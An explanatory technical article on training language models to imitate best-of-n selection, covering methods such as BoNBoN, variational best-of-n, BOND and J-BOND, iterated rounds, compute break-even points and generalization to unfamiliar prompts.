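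Training on every accepted answer favours easy prompts. With 16 attempts per prompt, a prompt the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 14 examples, while one it solves 5% of the time supplies fewer than one on average. Keeping one winner per prompt avoids this bias. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies the same bias whenever every prompt gets the same number of attempts. The effect can be large. In *Aletheia*, a RAFT variant that trained on every correct answer scored 51.2, and one that kept at most five per prompt scored 67.2.

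Researchers disagree about how much training loses by discarding incorrect answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, was competitive with PPO and GRPO on reasoning tasks. They attributed most of GRPO's advantage to the fact that it ignores prompts where every attempt fails, and proposed Reinforce-Rej, which also drops prompts where every attempt succeeds.

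*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reported a less favourable result for fine-tuning. It compared GRPO with fine-tuning on accepted answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a synthetic counting task, and the same prompts and checker for both methods. The hypotheses were fixed before any training run. GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points on curated prompts, 8.4 on easy ones and 9.2 on mixed ones. Three rounds of fine-tuning, with new samples each time, closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

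One synthetic task is not enough evidence to settle the question, and neither study distilled best-of-n with a graded reward model. Still, the second result is consistent with the gradient argument above, which is that rejected answers contain information that training on the selected answers uses poorly.

### BoNBoN: a contrast between best and worst

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and the worst of n answers that the reference model generates for each prompt before training starts. It adds a loss on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and the best-of-n distribution determines the target for this ratio.

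The derivation takes three steps:

1. Best-of-n changes the log probability of an answer at quantile Q by ln n + (n−1) ln Q. For the best and worst answers in a set, it therefore widens the gap between their log probabilities by (n−1) × ln(Q_best/Q_worst).
2. Given the best answer, the other n−1 quantiles are uniform between 0 and Q_best. The ratio Q_worst/Q_best is thus the smallest of n−1 uniform draws.
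3. The negative logarithm of a uniform draw is distributed like a random waiting time with mean 1, and the smallest draw corresponds to the longest wait. With n−1 waits running at once, the first ends after 1/(n−1) on average, the next after a further 1/(n−2), and so on until the last takes a further 1. The average longest wait is therefore H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1).

The average gap is (n−1)H. At n = 8, H is 2.593 and the gap is 18.15 nats. The contrast loss is the average over pairs of

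[ln(π(best)/π(worst)) − ln(ref(best)/ref(worst)) − (n−1)H]²,

where ref is the probability under the reference model. IPO, an earlier method for training on preference pairs, has the same form, with the target gap written as 1/(2β). Developers normally tune β by trial. Here it has to be 1/(2(n−1)H), which is about 0.028 at n = 8.

Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as the policy that minimizes this loss. However, their theorem fixes only the average gap, while the loss pulls every pair towards the same gap. Minimizing the contrast term therefore produces a policy that is close to best-of-n but not identical to it. For n = 2 and answers that never tie, the exact minimizer multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(2Q), whereas best-of-2 multiplies it by 2Q. The difference is small in practice, since the minimizing policy has a win rate of 65.7% at 0.15 nats and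 best-of-2 has 66.7% at 0.19 nats.

Used alone, the contrast loss has a worse defect, because it constrains only the ratio. The model can satisfy it by making both answers less probable, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the training data, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the loss on winners:

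α × (loss on winners) + (1−α) × (contrast loss).

α is set to 0.005 so that the two terms contribute about equally. With both terms, the model learns faster than it does from fine-tuning on winners alone, and the winners stay probable. But the training data is still a fixed set of answers from the reference model, so if training makes a new kind of answer more common, the data has no examples to correct this.

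### Variational best-of-n: training on the model's own answers

Backward KL averages over the answers that the model currently gives, so minimizing it means drawing new answers throughout training. This is the approach of Amini and colleagues. Let F(y) be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores strictly lower than y. In this notation, the exact best-of-n probability is

B(y) = (F(y) + ref(y))ⁿ − F(y)ⁿ,

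which is at least n × F(y)^(n−1) × ref(y). Substituting this into the negative of the backward KL, and dropping the constant ln n, leaves a lower bound:

(n−1) × average of ln F(y) − KL(π from reference).

Maximizing the simpler bound is ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the log quantile as the reward, so the model can be trained with PPO. Amini and colleagues report that this bound works about as well as the full objective.

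Sessa and colleagues derive the corresponding gradient. When answers rarely repeat, each sampled answer gets the weight

(n−1) ln Q − ln(π(y)/ref(y)),

and training makes answers with above-average weights more probable. With n = 8, an answer at quantile 0.9 that the model already gives twice as often as the reference model has a weight of −1.43. A median answer whose probability hasn't changed has −4.85. Both are negative, but subtracting the average weight of the other answers in the batch makes the better answer more probable and the median one less so. When the model matches best-of-n exactly, all the weights are equal and the average update is zero.

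The number of candidates, n, is now only a coefficient, so raising it from 10 to 100 doesn't require more samples, whereas fine-tuning on winners would need ten times as many. Estimating the quantiles does require samples, so before training, Amini and colleagues draw M answers per prompt from the reference model and record their scores. Their estimate of F for a new answer is the share of those M answers that score lower. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, and it is undefined if none of the M answers scores lower. In their summarization experiment, with n = 100 and M = 200, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

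One experiment tested how many sampled answers are needed to estimate the distribution of scores for a prompt. For each of 5,000 movie-review prompts, it compared an estimate from M answers with one from 600. The difference was statistically significant on 6.14% of prompts at M = 5, 1.14% at M = 100 and none at M = 250. Models trained to imitate best-of-10 were competitive even with M = 32, which took ten minutes of sampling on one GPU.

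That test measures the largest gap anywhere between the two distributions, so it is a weak check on their extremes. When n is large, the target probabilities are very sensitive to errors in the quantile estimates near the top. If an answer's true quantile is 0.99 and the estimate is 1, its target probability is 7% too high at n = 8 and 13 times as high as it should be at n = 256. Estimating quantiles from M sampled answers also can't distinguish among answers better than all M. Raising n therefore takes no extra computation only while the quantile estimates remain precise enough.

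Backward KL leads to errors like those of the narrow copy in the table. The model can drop some of the target's good answers with little penalty, and once it stops giving an answer, that answer no longer appears in the samples it learns from. Sessa and colleagues warn that this can cause the variety of the model's answers to collapse.

### BOND and J-BOND: both divergences at once

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a weighted average of the two divergences:

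(1−w) × forward KL + w × backward KL.

This is a weighted form of the Jeffreys divergence. At w = 0.5 it is 0.33 for the broad copy in the table and 0.67 for the narrow one, so it penalizes both kinds of error. Training on the forward part means fine-tuning on the best of n reference answers. The backward part uses answers drawn from the model in training, weighted by their estimated log quantiles. In the paper's summarization experiments, w = 0.5 reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone left the other higher.

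Monte Carlo estimation approximates an answer's quantile by counting how many of 16 reference answers score no higher. As an alternative, Sessa and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the prompt and the answer, the chance that a new reference answer would score no higher. This needed only one reference answer per prompt at each step and gave very similar results. Unlike counting, a predictor can also use what it has learned from other prompts.

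A large n remains awkward in BOND. The forward part still needs n answers per prompt, and the backward part is sensitive to small errors in the quantiles. Too large an n can also cause overoptimization, and developers can't easily tell in advance where that begins. J-BOND, the practical version, avoids choosing a large n by copying best-of-2 repeatedly. It compares the model in training, called the policy in this algorithm, with an anchor, which is a second copy of the model that starts as the reference model and follows the policy slowly. Each step works as follows:

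1. For every prompt in the batch, draw one answer from the policy and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. For the forward part, raise the probability of the better anchor answer.
3. For the backward part, give the policy's answer a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtract ln(policy probability/anchor probability), and use the result as the answer's weight in the policy gradient.
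4. If desired, add a further KL penalty that holds the policy near the anchor.
5. Update the policy, then move each of the anchor's weights a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's. Sessa and colleagues used η = 0.02 in their main comparison.

The reward of −ln 16 replaces a quantile estimate that would be almost useless with two samples. An answer at quantile Q scores below both anchor answers with probability (1−Q)², so a penalty of c gives it an expected reward of −c(1−Q)². Sessa and colleagues chose c so that this equals ln Q for a median answer (Q = 1/2), which requires c/4 = ln 2, so c = 4 ln 2 = ln 16, or about 2.77.

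| Quantile of the policy's answer | Ideal reward, ln Q | Expected J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is good over most of the range but penalizes the very worst answers much too little. Best-of-2 almost never selects an answer at the bottom of the ranking, whereas a policy that fully optimized the J-BOND reward would only reduce that answer's probability relative to the best one to 1/16 of what it was. The forward part of the loss doesn't fix this, since forward KL also allows some probability on bad answers. Repetition helps because each round applies the same penalty again.

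Moving the anchor a little at every step kept the policy closer to the reference model, for the same reward, than replacing the anchor every 50 steps. Google used J-BOND to fine-tune several open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1.

### What repeated rounds add up to

Repeated rounds of best-of-n with a small n have the same effect as one round with a larger n. Best-of-n on the reference model returns an answer with a quantile below t with probability tⁿ. Applying best-of-n again to that distribution changes the probability to (tⁿ)ⁿ = t^(n²), the same as for best-of-n² on the reference model. After T exact rounds, the target is best-of-n^T on the original reference model.

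| Rounds of best-of-2 | Effective n | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Likelihood-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 1,024 |

With ten rounds, each comparison needs only two candidates, whereas direct selection would need 1,024. This works because each round makes good answers more common among the next round's candidates. The same arithmetic applies to repeated fine-tuning on winners, so three rounds of best-of-16 would match best-of-4,096 if each round were exact.

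The likelihood-ratio bound weakens with each round, which is easy to overlook because the effect of any one round looks small. Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous answer once in a million draws. One round of best-of-2 can at most double that rate, but ten rounds can raise it to about one in a thousand. This limit is guaranteed only if each trained model imitates best-of-2 exactly. If each round instead makes some answer 2.2 times as likely, ten rounds make it about 2,700 times as likely.

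The effective n is also hard to know when the anchor moves continuously. Sessa and colleagues compare η = 0.02 to replacing the anchor about every 50 steps, so 500 steps would amount to ten rounds only if the policy matched its target in each 50-step period. A developer can estimate the effective n after training from the policy's win rate against the reference model, since best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of those comparisons. The estimate becomes unreliable at high win rates, where a rise from 99.8% to 99.9% doubles n from about 500 to about 1,000. The estimate also assumes that the policy still has the shape of a best-of-n distribution.

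Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that if each round replaces the policy with its exact best-of-n version, the probability of every answer below the top score eventually falls to zero. Answers tied for the top score keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, which has no other influence on the result. If the top-scoring answer exploits an error in the reward model, the final policy always gives that answer.

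They describe this endpoint as the Nash equilibrium of a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as the opponent's. At an equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by changing its policy while the opponent's stays the same.

They also analysed a version that mixes some of the original reference model back in after every round. It converges to an equilibrium of the same game with an added penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. When answers never tie, a short calculation gives the effective n at which it can settle. The best reply to a given opponent multiplies the reference probabilities by P^(1/β), where P is the probability of matching or beating the opponent's answer. Against best-of-m, P is Q^m, so the reply's factor is Q^(m/β). This is best-of-m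 again only if m/β = m − 1, which gives

m = β/(β−1).

With β = 2 the process settles at best-of-2, and with β = 1.1 at best-of-11. At β = 1 or below, no finite m solves the equation, and the policy drifts towards the top-scoring answers over successive rounds despite the mixing. The penalty β has to exceed 1 because the opponent improves along with the policy. If quantiles are measured against the fixed reference model instead, any positive penalty gives a finite n.

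The log payoff is hard to estimate from samples, so the WIND algorithm uses the plain win rate. With no penalty, the endpoint of repeated best-of-n also solves the win-rate game. With a small penalty β, the two games' solutions differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially in 1/β. In each iteration, WIND draws two answers to a prompt from the current model and has a judge pick the better one. It then uses a squared loss to fit the model's score for one answer to a weighted average of that answer's scores under the current and reference models, plus a bonus if the answer won. Least squares recovers the average of noisy outcomes, so one opponent per answer is enough.

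Yang and colleagues prove that WIND converges under strong assumptions, including that the model can represent every update exactly. Their bound on the remaining KL divergence contains the term 2δ/β, where δ is the judge's largest error in any win probability. The guarantee therefore weakens as the penalty β gets smaller. With δ = 0.01, the term is 0.02 nats at β = 1 and 0.2 nats at β = 0.1.

J-BOND has no such link to the original reference model after the first steps, because both of its KL terms are measured against the moving anchor. It therefore resembles the version without mixing, and the effective n depends largely on when the developers stop training.

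## How close the trained copy comes, and what each procedure costs

Two studies from 2024 compared a distilled model with best-of-n on the same tasks, and best-of-n performed better in both. The size of the gap depends on the training method, n and the sampling temperature. A distilled model can still be the better choice because it takes less compute to run.

### Fidelity measurements from 2024

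Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on single-turn dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Their reference model was a fine-tuned version of the open model Pythia-2.8B. They used the same off-the-shelf reward model to rank the eight candidates and to score the final results, so the experiment measures how well training copies the selection, not whether people would like the selected answers better.

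On dialogue, the BoNBoN model beat the reference model about 85% of the time. Exact best-of-8 wins 8/9 of such comparisons, or 88.9%, and exact selection would reach 85% with between five and six candidates. The BoNBoN model also kept its answers close to their original length. Gui and colleagues compared it with IPO and with DPO (direct preference optimization), another method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. At settings that matched BoNBoN's win rate, both methods nearly doubled the average answer length. When a user asked for a list of dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in 7 words, while the IPO model took 55.

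BoNBoN's loss contains a target for the gap between the best and worst answers. Gui and colleagues derived this target from the best-of-n distribution. Models they trained with other targets either won less often or wrote much longer answers, which is good evidence that the derived target is close to the right one, at least for these two tasks.

Amini and colleagues included best-of-n itself in their tests of variational best-of-n. In the first test, a GPT-2 model continued movie reviews, and a classifier scored each continuation for positive sentiment. The researchers trained many models with each training method, varying how far training could move them from the reference model, and measured win rate, average reward and KL divergence on 512 new prompts. Best-of-n had the best trade-offs between quality and divergence. The table compares the trained models by their share of the Pareto front,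 which consists of the models that no other trained model beats on both measures.

| Training method | Share of front, win rate and KL | Share of front, average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

A method's share also depends on how many settings the researchers tried, so these percentages are only a rough ranking. Still, BoNBoN did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments.

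The second test used summarization, with Pythia-2.8B as the reference model and n = 100. Selection and training used one reward model, and a larger one, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored the results. Best-of-100 had the highest win rates and average rewards at all four sampling temperatures, from 0.25 to 1, and variational best-of-n came closest to it overall. For one Reddit post that Amini and colleagues print, the larger reward model scored the reference model's summary at 3.08, PPO's at 4.59, variational best-of-n's at 6.79 and best-of-100's at 9.18. On this one example, variational best-of-n achieved about 60% of best-of-100's gain over the reference model.

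Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive only at the two lower temperatures. At the higher ones, their average reward fell close to the reference model's or below it. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while a low temperature favours the most probable answers and hides errors in the rest of the distribution. A good result at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence that a model has copied the whole best-of-n distribution.

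Sessa and colleagues tracked the distance between the distilled model and its target, which neither of the other two studies did. They tested BOND on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, using T5, an older Google language model, and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. Every 500 training steps, they estimated the forward and backward KL divergences from the best-of-n distribution for n = 4, 8 and 16. Weighting the two divergences equally in the loss kept its advantage at all three values of n. This loss also raised the average log quantile about as much as training on backward KL alone, while training on forward KL alone lagged behind.

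These estimates have limited precision because Sessa and colleagues computed each quantile from 32 reference answers. At the top of the ranking, a difference of one reference answer changes the estimated target probability by 10% at n = 4, 25% at n = 8 and 61% at n = 16. A simpler check is to compute the model's average log quantile, which is −1/n for an exact copy of best-of-n, or −0.125 for n = 8. A different average means the copy is inaccurate, although a model with the wrong distribution can also average −1/n.

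They also compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They ran REINFORCE with four strengths of KL penalty, and J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same divergence than REINFORCE did with any of them. The comparison didn't include best-of-n, so it shows that J-BOND trains well but not how faithfully it copies best-of-n.

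These results all date from 2024 and come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model might copy selection more accurately, so the measured gaps are a poor guide to the gap in a current frontier model.

### Where the gap comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, so a copy of best-of-n must build the effect of selection into the probability of every token. Dai and Du derive the correct token probabilities for any exponentially tilted policy. Best-of-n is such a policy if the reward is the log quantile, and for best-of-n their formula becomes

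next-token probability = reference probability × A(with the token) / A(without it).

Here Q is the reward quantile of the finished answer, and A is the average of Q^(n−1) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. Before the first token, A is always 1/n, which is 0.125 for n = 8. Suppose the reference model starts half of its answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and A is 0.2 after "Yes" and 0.05 after "No". The copy should then start with "Yes" 80% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.2/0.125 = 0.8.

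Best-of-n identifies which openings lead to good answers by completing eight answers and scoring them. The distilled model can only predict this from the text so far, with one pass through the network per token. Dai and Du describe the exact calculation as intractable, so the copy's accuracy depends on how well a network of limited size can approximate it. The approximation is probably worst when an answer's quality depends on something that comes late, such as the last step of a calculation.

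Limited training data is another source of error. A single winner gives very little information about the distribution of winners for its prompt, so the model must learn the effect of selection by combining evidence across prompts. Gui and colleagues had only 14,764 prompts for summarization.

Methods that estimate quantiles use more of the sampled answers, but the estimates are noisy. If an answer's true quantile is 0.9, an estimate from 16 reference answers has a standard error of 0.075. At n = 8, an estimate that is one standard error too low nearly halves the answer's target probability, and one that is one standard error too high multiplies it by 1.75. Amini and colleagues found that average reward and win rate tended to rise with the number of reference answers.

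Even with perfect data, the optimizer may not find the best model. Variational best-of-n uses PPO, which fell well short of the best possible trade-off in the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. No published experiment here separates how much of the gap is due to the optimizer and how much to data or model size.

The amount of data needed has a theoretical lower limit. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) studies a related problem called sharpening, in which a model learns to give the answers it already scores highest, for example those with the highest log probability. The analysis covers algorithms that draw answers from the reference model and evaluate them, including fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. It measures difficulty with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the reference model's probability of giving a top-scoring answer. For the hardest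 classes of model, the number of samples that any such algorithm needs grows at least polynomially with this coefficient and also depends on the accuracy required.

If the reference model gives the top answer 1% of the time, the coverage coefficient is 100. Best-of-8 then returns that answer only 7.7% of the time, so most of the winners in a best-of-8 training set are other answers. Finding it 95% of the time takes about 300 draws per prompt. Sharpening, which aims for the top answer, is therefore more demanding than copying best-of-8. The bound matters most to developers who want to copy selection with a very large n. It may not be a severe obstacle in practice, since *Self-Improvement in Language Models* cites several experiments in which ordinary language models gave good answers often enough for the coefficient to be small.

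### A close copy can still break the likelihood-ratio bound

Best-of-n selection makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, but a model trained to imitate best-of-n has no such limit if the imitation is imperfect.

Suppose the reference model gives one dangerous answer to a prompt once in a million draws, and the reward model mistakenly ranks it first. Best-of-8 then returns it about 8 times in a million. Suppose also that a distilled model gives this answer once in a thousand draws but otherwise matches best-of-8, with the probabilities of all other answers scaled down slightly. Its forward KL divergence from best-of-8 is 0.00095 nats and its backward KL divergence is 0.0038 nats. Best-of-8 itself is 1.20 nats from the reference model, so by either measure the copy looks almost exact. Yet the dangerous answer is 1,000 times as likely as under the reference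 model, while best-of-8 can make an answer at most 8 times as likely. The copy exceeds that bound by a factor of 125.

Forward KL is insensitive to this kind of error however the reward model scores the answer, because raising the probability of a rare answer to ε adds at most about ε nats. Backward KL is more sensitive if the reward model ranks the dangerous answer last. Best-of-8 then almost never returns that answer, and the same copy would have a backward KL divergence of about 0.10 nats. Backward KL therefore gives some protection against bad answers that the reward model scores low, but little against those it scores high. Averaging over prompts makes the error even harder to detect, because if one prompt in a hundred has such an answer, all these figures are a hundred times smaller.

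Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. An evaluator who drew 512 answers to this prompt, as many as there were test prompts in the sentiment experiment, would have a 60% chance of never seeing the dangerous one. A developer with a particular answer in mind can check it more reliably by computing its probability under both models and seeing whether the ratio exceeds n.

The 2024 experiments don't show how often this happens, because they measured win rates, average rewards, answer lengths and average divergences, none of which would reveal a change in such rare answers.

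### When training pays for itself

Whether distillation saves computation depends on the number of queries. Suppose that training costs as much as generating T answers. Each query to the distilled model then saves n − 1 generations, and training pays for itself after

T/(n−1) queries.

With T = 2 million and n = 8, training saves compute overall only after about 286,000 queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach that number in about seven hours, but a research group with a few thousand prompts to answer would not reach it.

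Sampling alone can account for much of the compute used in training. Gui and colleagues used 106,754 dialogue prompts with eight answers each, or about 854,000 generations. A trained model that generates one answer per query instead of eight would need about 122,000 queries to save that many. Training also requires compute for the weight updates and any failed runs. Amini and colleagues reduce the compute for repeated runs by scoring the reference model's answers once and reusing the scores each time they try new training settings. In their experiments, training then took as long as ordinary PPO.

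Selection also has to score every candidate. If scoring one answer costs a fraction s of generating it, best-of-n costs n(1+s) generations per query, and the break-even point falls to

T/(n(1+s) − 1).

For s = 0.1 and the same T and n, training breaks even after about 256,000 queries. Scoring usually takes less compute than generation when the two models are the same size, because a reward model can process a finished answer in one pass while the generator needs a pass for each token. With a reward model so large that s = 1, training would break even after about 133,000 queries.

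These formulas include only the compute used to write answers. Processing the prompt also takes compute, but a well-designed system does it once and reuses the result for all the candidates. When the task is to summarize a long document in one line, best-of-8 may therefore take far less than eight times the compute of a single answer.

With enough hardware, best-of-n can generate all the candidates in parallel, so waiting time can increase much less than computation. The user still waits for the slowest candidate and for the scoring. If generation takes 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds and a roughly normal distribution, the slowest of eight takes about 12.8 seconds. The delay before the first word makes a bigger difference to the user, because a distilled model can display its answer as it writes, whereas best-of-n can't show anything until it has selected a candidate.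 Parallel generation also doesn't reduce the total work, and Amini and colleagues note that the same hardware can still serve only 1/n as many queries.

Selection is more flexible than distillation. An operator can use one candidate for a simple question and 64 for a difficult one, or lower n when traffic is heavy, while a distilled model's n is fixed during training. This can be valuable because problems differ in how much they benefit from extra candidates. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, looked for the best n and temperature for each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Easy problems needed few candidates and a low temperature, and hard ones tended to need more candidates and a higher temperature.

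Frequent updates are another reason to prefer selection. Each time a developer changes the reward model or the reference model, the distilled model needs retraining and the count of queries toward breaking even restarts. In the first example, a developer who updates the reward model every month would need about 286,000 queries a month for distillation to break even. Selection needs only sampled text and a scorer, so it also works with a model available only through a paid interface. Distillation as described here requires access to the weights.

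The two procedures can also be combined by applying best-of-n to the trained copy. The effective n multiplies, as it does with repeated rounds of distillation, so best-of-8 applied to an exact copy of best-of-8 is equivalent to best-of-64 but needs only eight draws per query. With a real copy, the gain will be smaller if training has removed good answers that selection could otherwise have found.

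### Training a model for use with selection

Distillation tries to make the selector unnecessary. Inference-aware fine-tuning, the method of Chow and colleagues, keeps the selector and trains the model to supply it with better candidates. In both cases training changes the weights, but the objectives are different:

- Distillation makes one draw from the trained model resemble best-of-n on the reference model.
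- Inference-aware fine-tuning maximizes the reward of the answer that best-of-n selects from the trained model's own draws.

The second objective rewards variety. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of a set of problems, strategy B solves only the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which will work. A model that always uses A solves 60% of the problems, however many answers it draws. A model that picks either strategy with equal probability on each draw solves 50% with one draw. With eight draws and a perfect checker, it solves 99.6%, because it fails only if all eight draws use the wrong strategy. Training for best-of-8 therefore favours the second model, although training for single answers would favour the first.

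The same preference appears in the mathematics of the training updates. If a model solves a problem with probability p per draw, at least one of n draws succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. The benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of this expression,

n(1−p)^(n−1).

For n = 32, the derivative is 23 when p = 0.01, 1.2 when p = 0.1 and practically zero when p = 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes p itself, so its derivative is always 1. The inference-aware objective therefore concentrates training on problems that the model rarely solves, and gives practically no reward for increasing p on problems that it already solves half the time.

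Chow and colleagues tested the method on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They measured best-of-32 accuracy, the share of problems on which a learned verifier picks a correct answer from 32 candidates, and pass@32, the share on which at least one of the 32 is correct. On MATH, training raised best-of-32 accuracy by 4 percentage points, to 30.8%, and pass@32 by 7 points, to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

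One version of the method had the verifier choose among the candidates during training, as it would in use, and rewarded the chosen answer only if it was correct. This improved best-of-32 accuracy but did little for pass@32. Another version used the true answers for selection as well as reward. It improved pass@32 but helped less when the learned verifier made the choice. Before this training, a correct answer was among the 32 candidates for 60% of problems, but the verifier chose one for only 26.8%. Much of the possible improvement was therefore in the selector, and a model distilled from this selector would learn to copy its mistakes.

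Training for selection doesn't always make single answers worse. In the version that used the verifier, single-draw accuracy on MATH rose from 22% to 26%. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) found more of a trade-off in *Compute Aligned Training*. Their method multiplies each standard training update by a factor that depends on how much the example would help after selection, which adds almost no computation. They used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH and compared the result with standard fine-tuning of the same model.

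| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Aligned to 4 draws | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| Aligned to 16 draws | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Aligned to 64 draws | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The standard errors range from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The 7.8-point gain at 64 draws is well above that range, but the 2.3-point loss at one draw could be partly due to chance.

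For best-of-n with graded rewards, Ousherovitch and Tewari derive the weight nQ^(n−1), where Q is now the share of the current model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by this same factor. A distillation method uses the factor to define the distribution the model should copy, whereas Ousherovitch and Tewari use it to set how strongly each answer affects the next update. With n = 8, a top-ranked answer has a weight of 8 and a median answer 0.06, so training barely penalizes the model for bad answers as long as it also produces some very good ones.

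They tested this version only on protein design, with the protein model ProtGPT2. In the harder of two tasks, the model had to generate a sequence whose hydrophobicity, or tendency to repel water, balanced that of a given protein. With a single draw, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 7.26 on average and a model trained for best-of-4 scored 5.82. With four draws, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 8.02 and the best-of-4 model scored 9.05. With 32 draws, the scores were 8.89 and 9.94. On this task, an operator who trained a model for best-of-4 and later removed the selector to save money would get worse answers than from ordinary training.

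## Performance on new and unfamiliar prompts

On an unfamiliar prompt, best-of-n still uses the reward model to choose among candidates, while a distilled model answers without it. Best-of-n gives a bad answer when the reward model ranks the candidates wrongly or none of them is good, whereas the distilled model does so when the improvement it learned on the training prompts doesn't carry over.

### When each procedure fails

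Suppose a company has trained its reward model and its distilled model on short everyday questions in English. The table gives a hypothetical new prompt for each combination of success and failure of the two models.

| | Training carries over | Training doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model ranks well | Both do well. The prompt is an everyday question on a topic missing from the training data. | Best-of-n does better. The prompt is in Portuguese. The reward model still scores good answers highest, but the distilled model improved only in English. |
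| Reward model ranks badly | The distilled model does better. The prompt is a 50-page report to summarize, and the reward model's scores are close to random on such long inputs. The distilled model still writes clearly. | Both do badly. The prompt is a question about foreign tax law. The reward model favours confident answers, and the distilled model has learned to write them. |

The win rate of best-of-n on a new prompt depends on how well the reward model ranks the answers. If it ranks them exactly as the user would, best-of-8 beats the reference model 89% of the time. If the scores are random, the rate is 50%, the same as for a distilled model whose training has no effect on the new prompt. If the ranking is reversed, best-of-8 returns the worst of its eight candidates and wins 11% of the time.

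Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-n can't help if the reference model almost never gives a good answer. The distilled model starts from the same reference model, so it will usually do badly too. It can do better if training has taught it a general skill, such as checking its arithmetic, because the likelihood-ratio bound on best-of-n doesn't apply to the distilled model's new weights.

### An analysis with bit strings

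*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) compares fine-tuning with best-of-n in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each prompt is a string of zeros and ones, the answer is T more bits, and a target rule determines which answer is correct. The reward is 1 or 0, based on either the last bit alone or the whole answer.

Both learners get m training examples:

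- The fine-tuning learner sees prompts with correct answers. From a fixed class of rules for predicting the next bit, it picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes when it predicts each bit from the correct bits before it.
- The best-of-n learner sees answers from a reference model, each with a label of right or wrong. Every rule in the same class defines a possible reward model, which accepts the answers that agree with the rule's own output. The learner picks the reward model that disagrees with the fewest labels, draws n candidates for each new prompt, and returns one that this reward model accepts.

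If the class contains the target rule, both learners approach a perfect score as m grows. The table gives upper bounds on their failure rates, omitting constant factors. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns the class can fit. The constant c is −ln(1−α), where α is the reference model's lowest probability of answering correctly on any prompt.

| | Reward depends on the last bit | Reward depends on the whole answer |
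|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | d × ln T / m | d × ln T / m |
| Best-of-n | d × T × ln m / (c × m) | d × ln T × ln m / (c × m) |

The main difference is in the first column. When answers grow from 10 bits to 1,000, ln T triples, while T becomes 100 times as large. Somerstep and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't always avoid this dependence on T, however many candidates it draws. This is probably because a fine-tuning example shows the correct bit at all T positions, whereas a label for the last bit gives one bit of information about a process with T steps.

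Best-of-n also needs enough candidates to include a correct one. The analysis sets n to ln m / c, where m is the number of training examples and c is larger when the reference model is right more often. With 10,000 training examples, n is 14 if the reference model is right half the time and 88 if it is right 10% of the time.

Fine-tuning can lose its advantage if no rule in the class matches the target. Suppose the correct answer to every prompt is 001, only the last bit affects the reward, and the class has two rules. Rule A always writes 1. Rule B also starts with 1. If given the correct first bit, it writes the rest correctly, but after its own wrong first bit it ends with 0. During training, the model predicts each bit from the correct earlier bits, so rule A makes two mistakes per answer and rule B makes one. Fine-tuning therefore picks rule B, which always ends with 0 in use and gets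 no reward, although rule A would have gotten the full reward.

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means training on correct earlier tokens. Somerstep and colleagues prove that such failures can occur no matter how many training examples there are. Best-of-n avoids the problem in this example because the reward model based on rule A accepts exactly the answers that end in 1.

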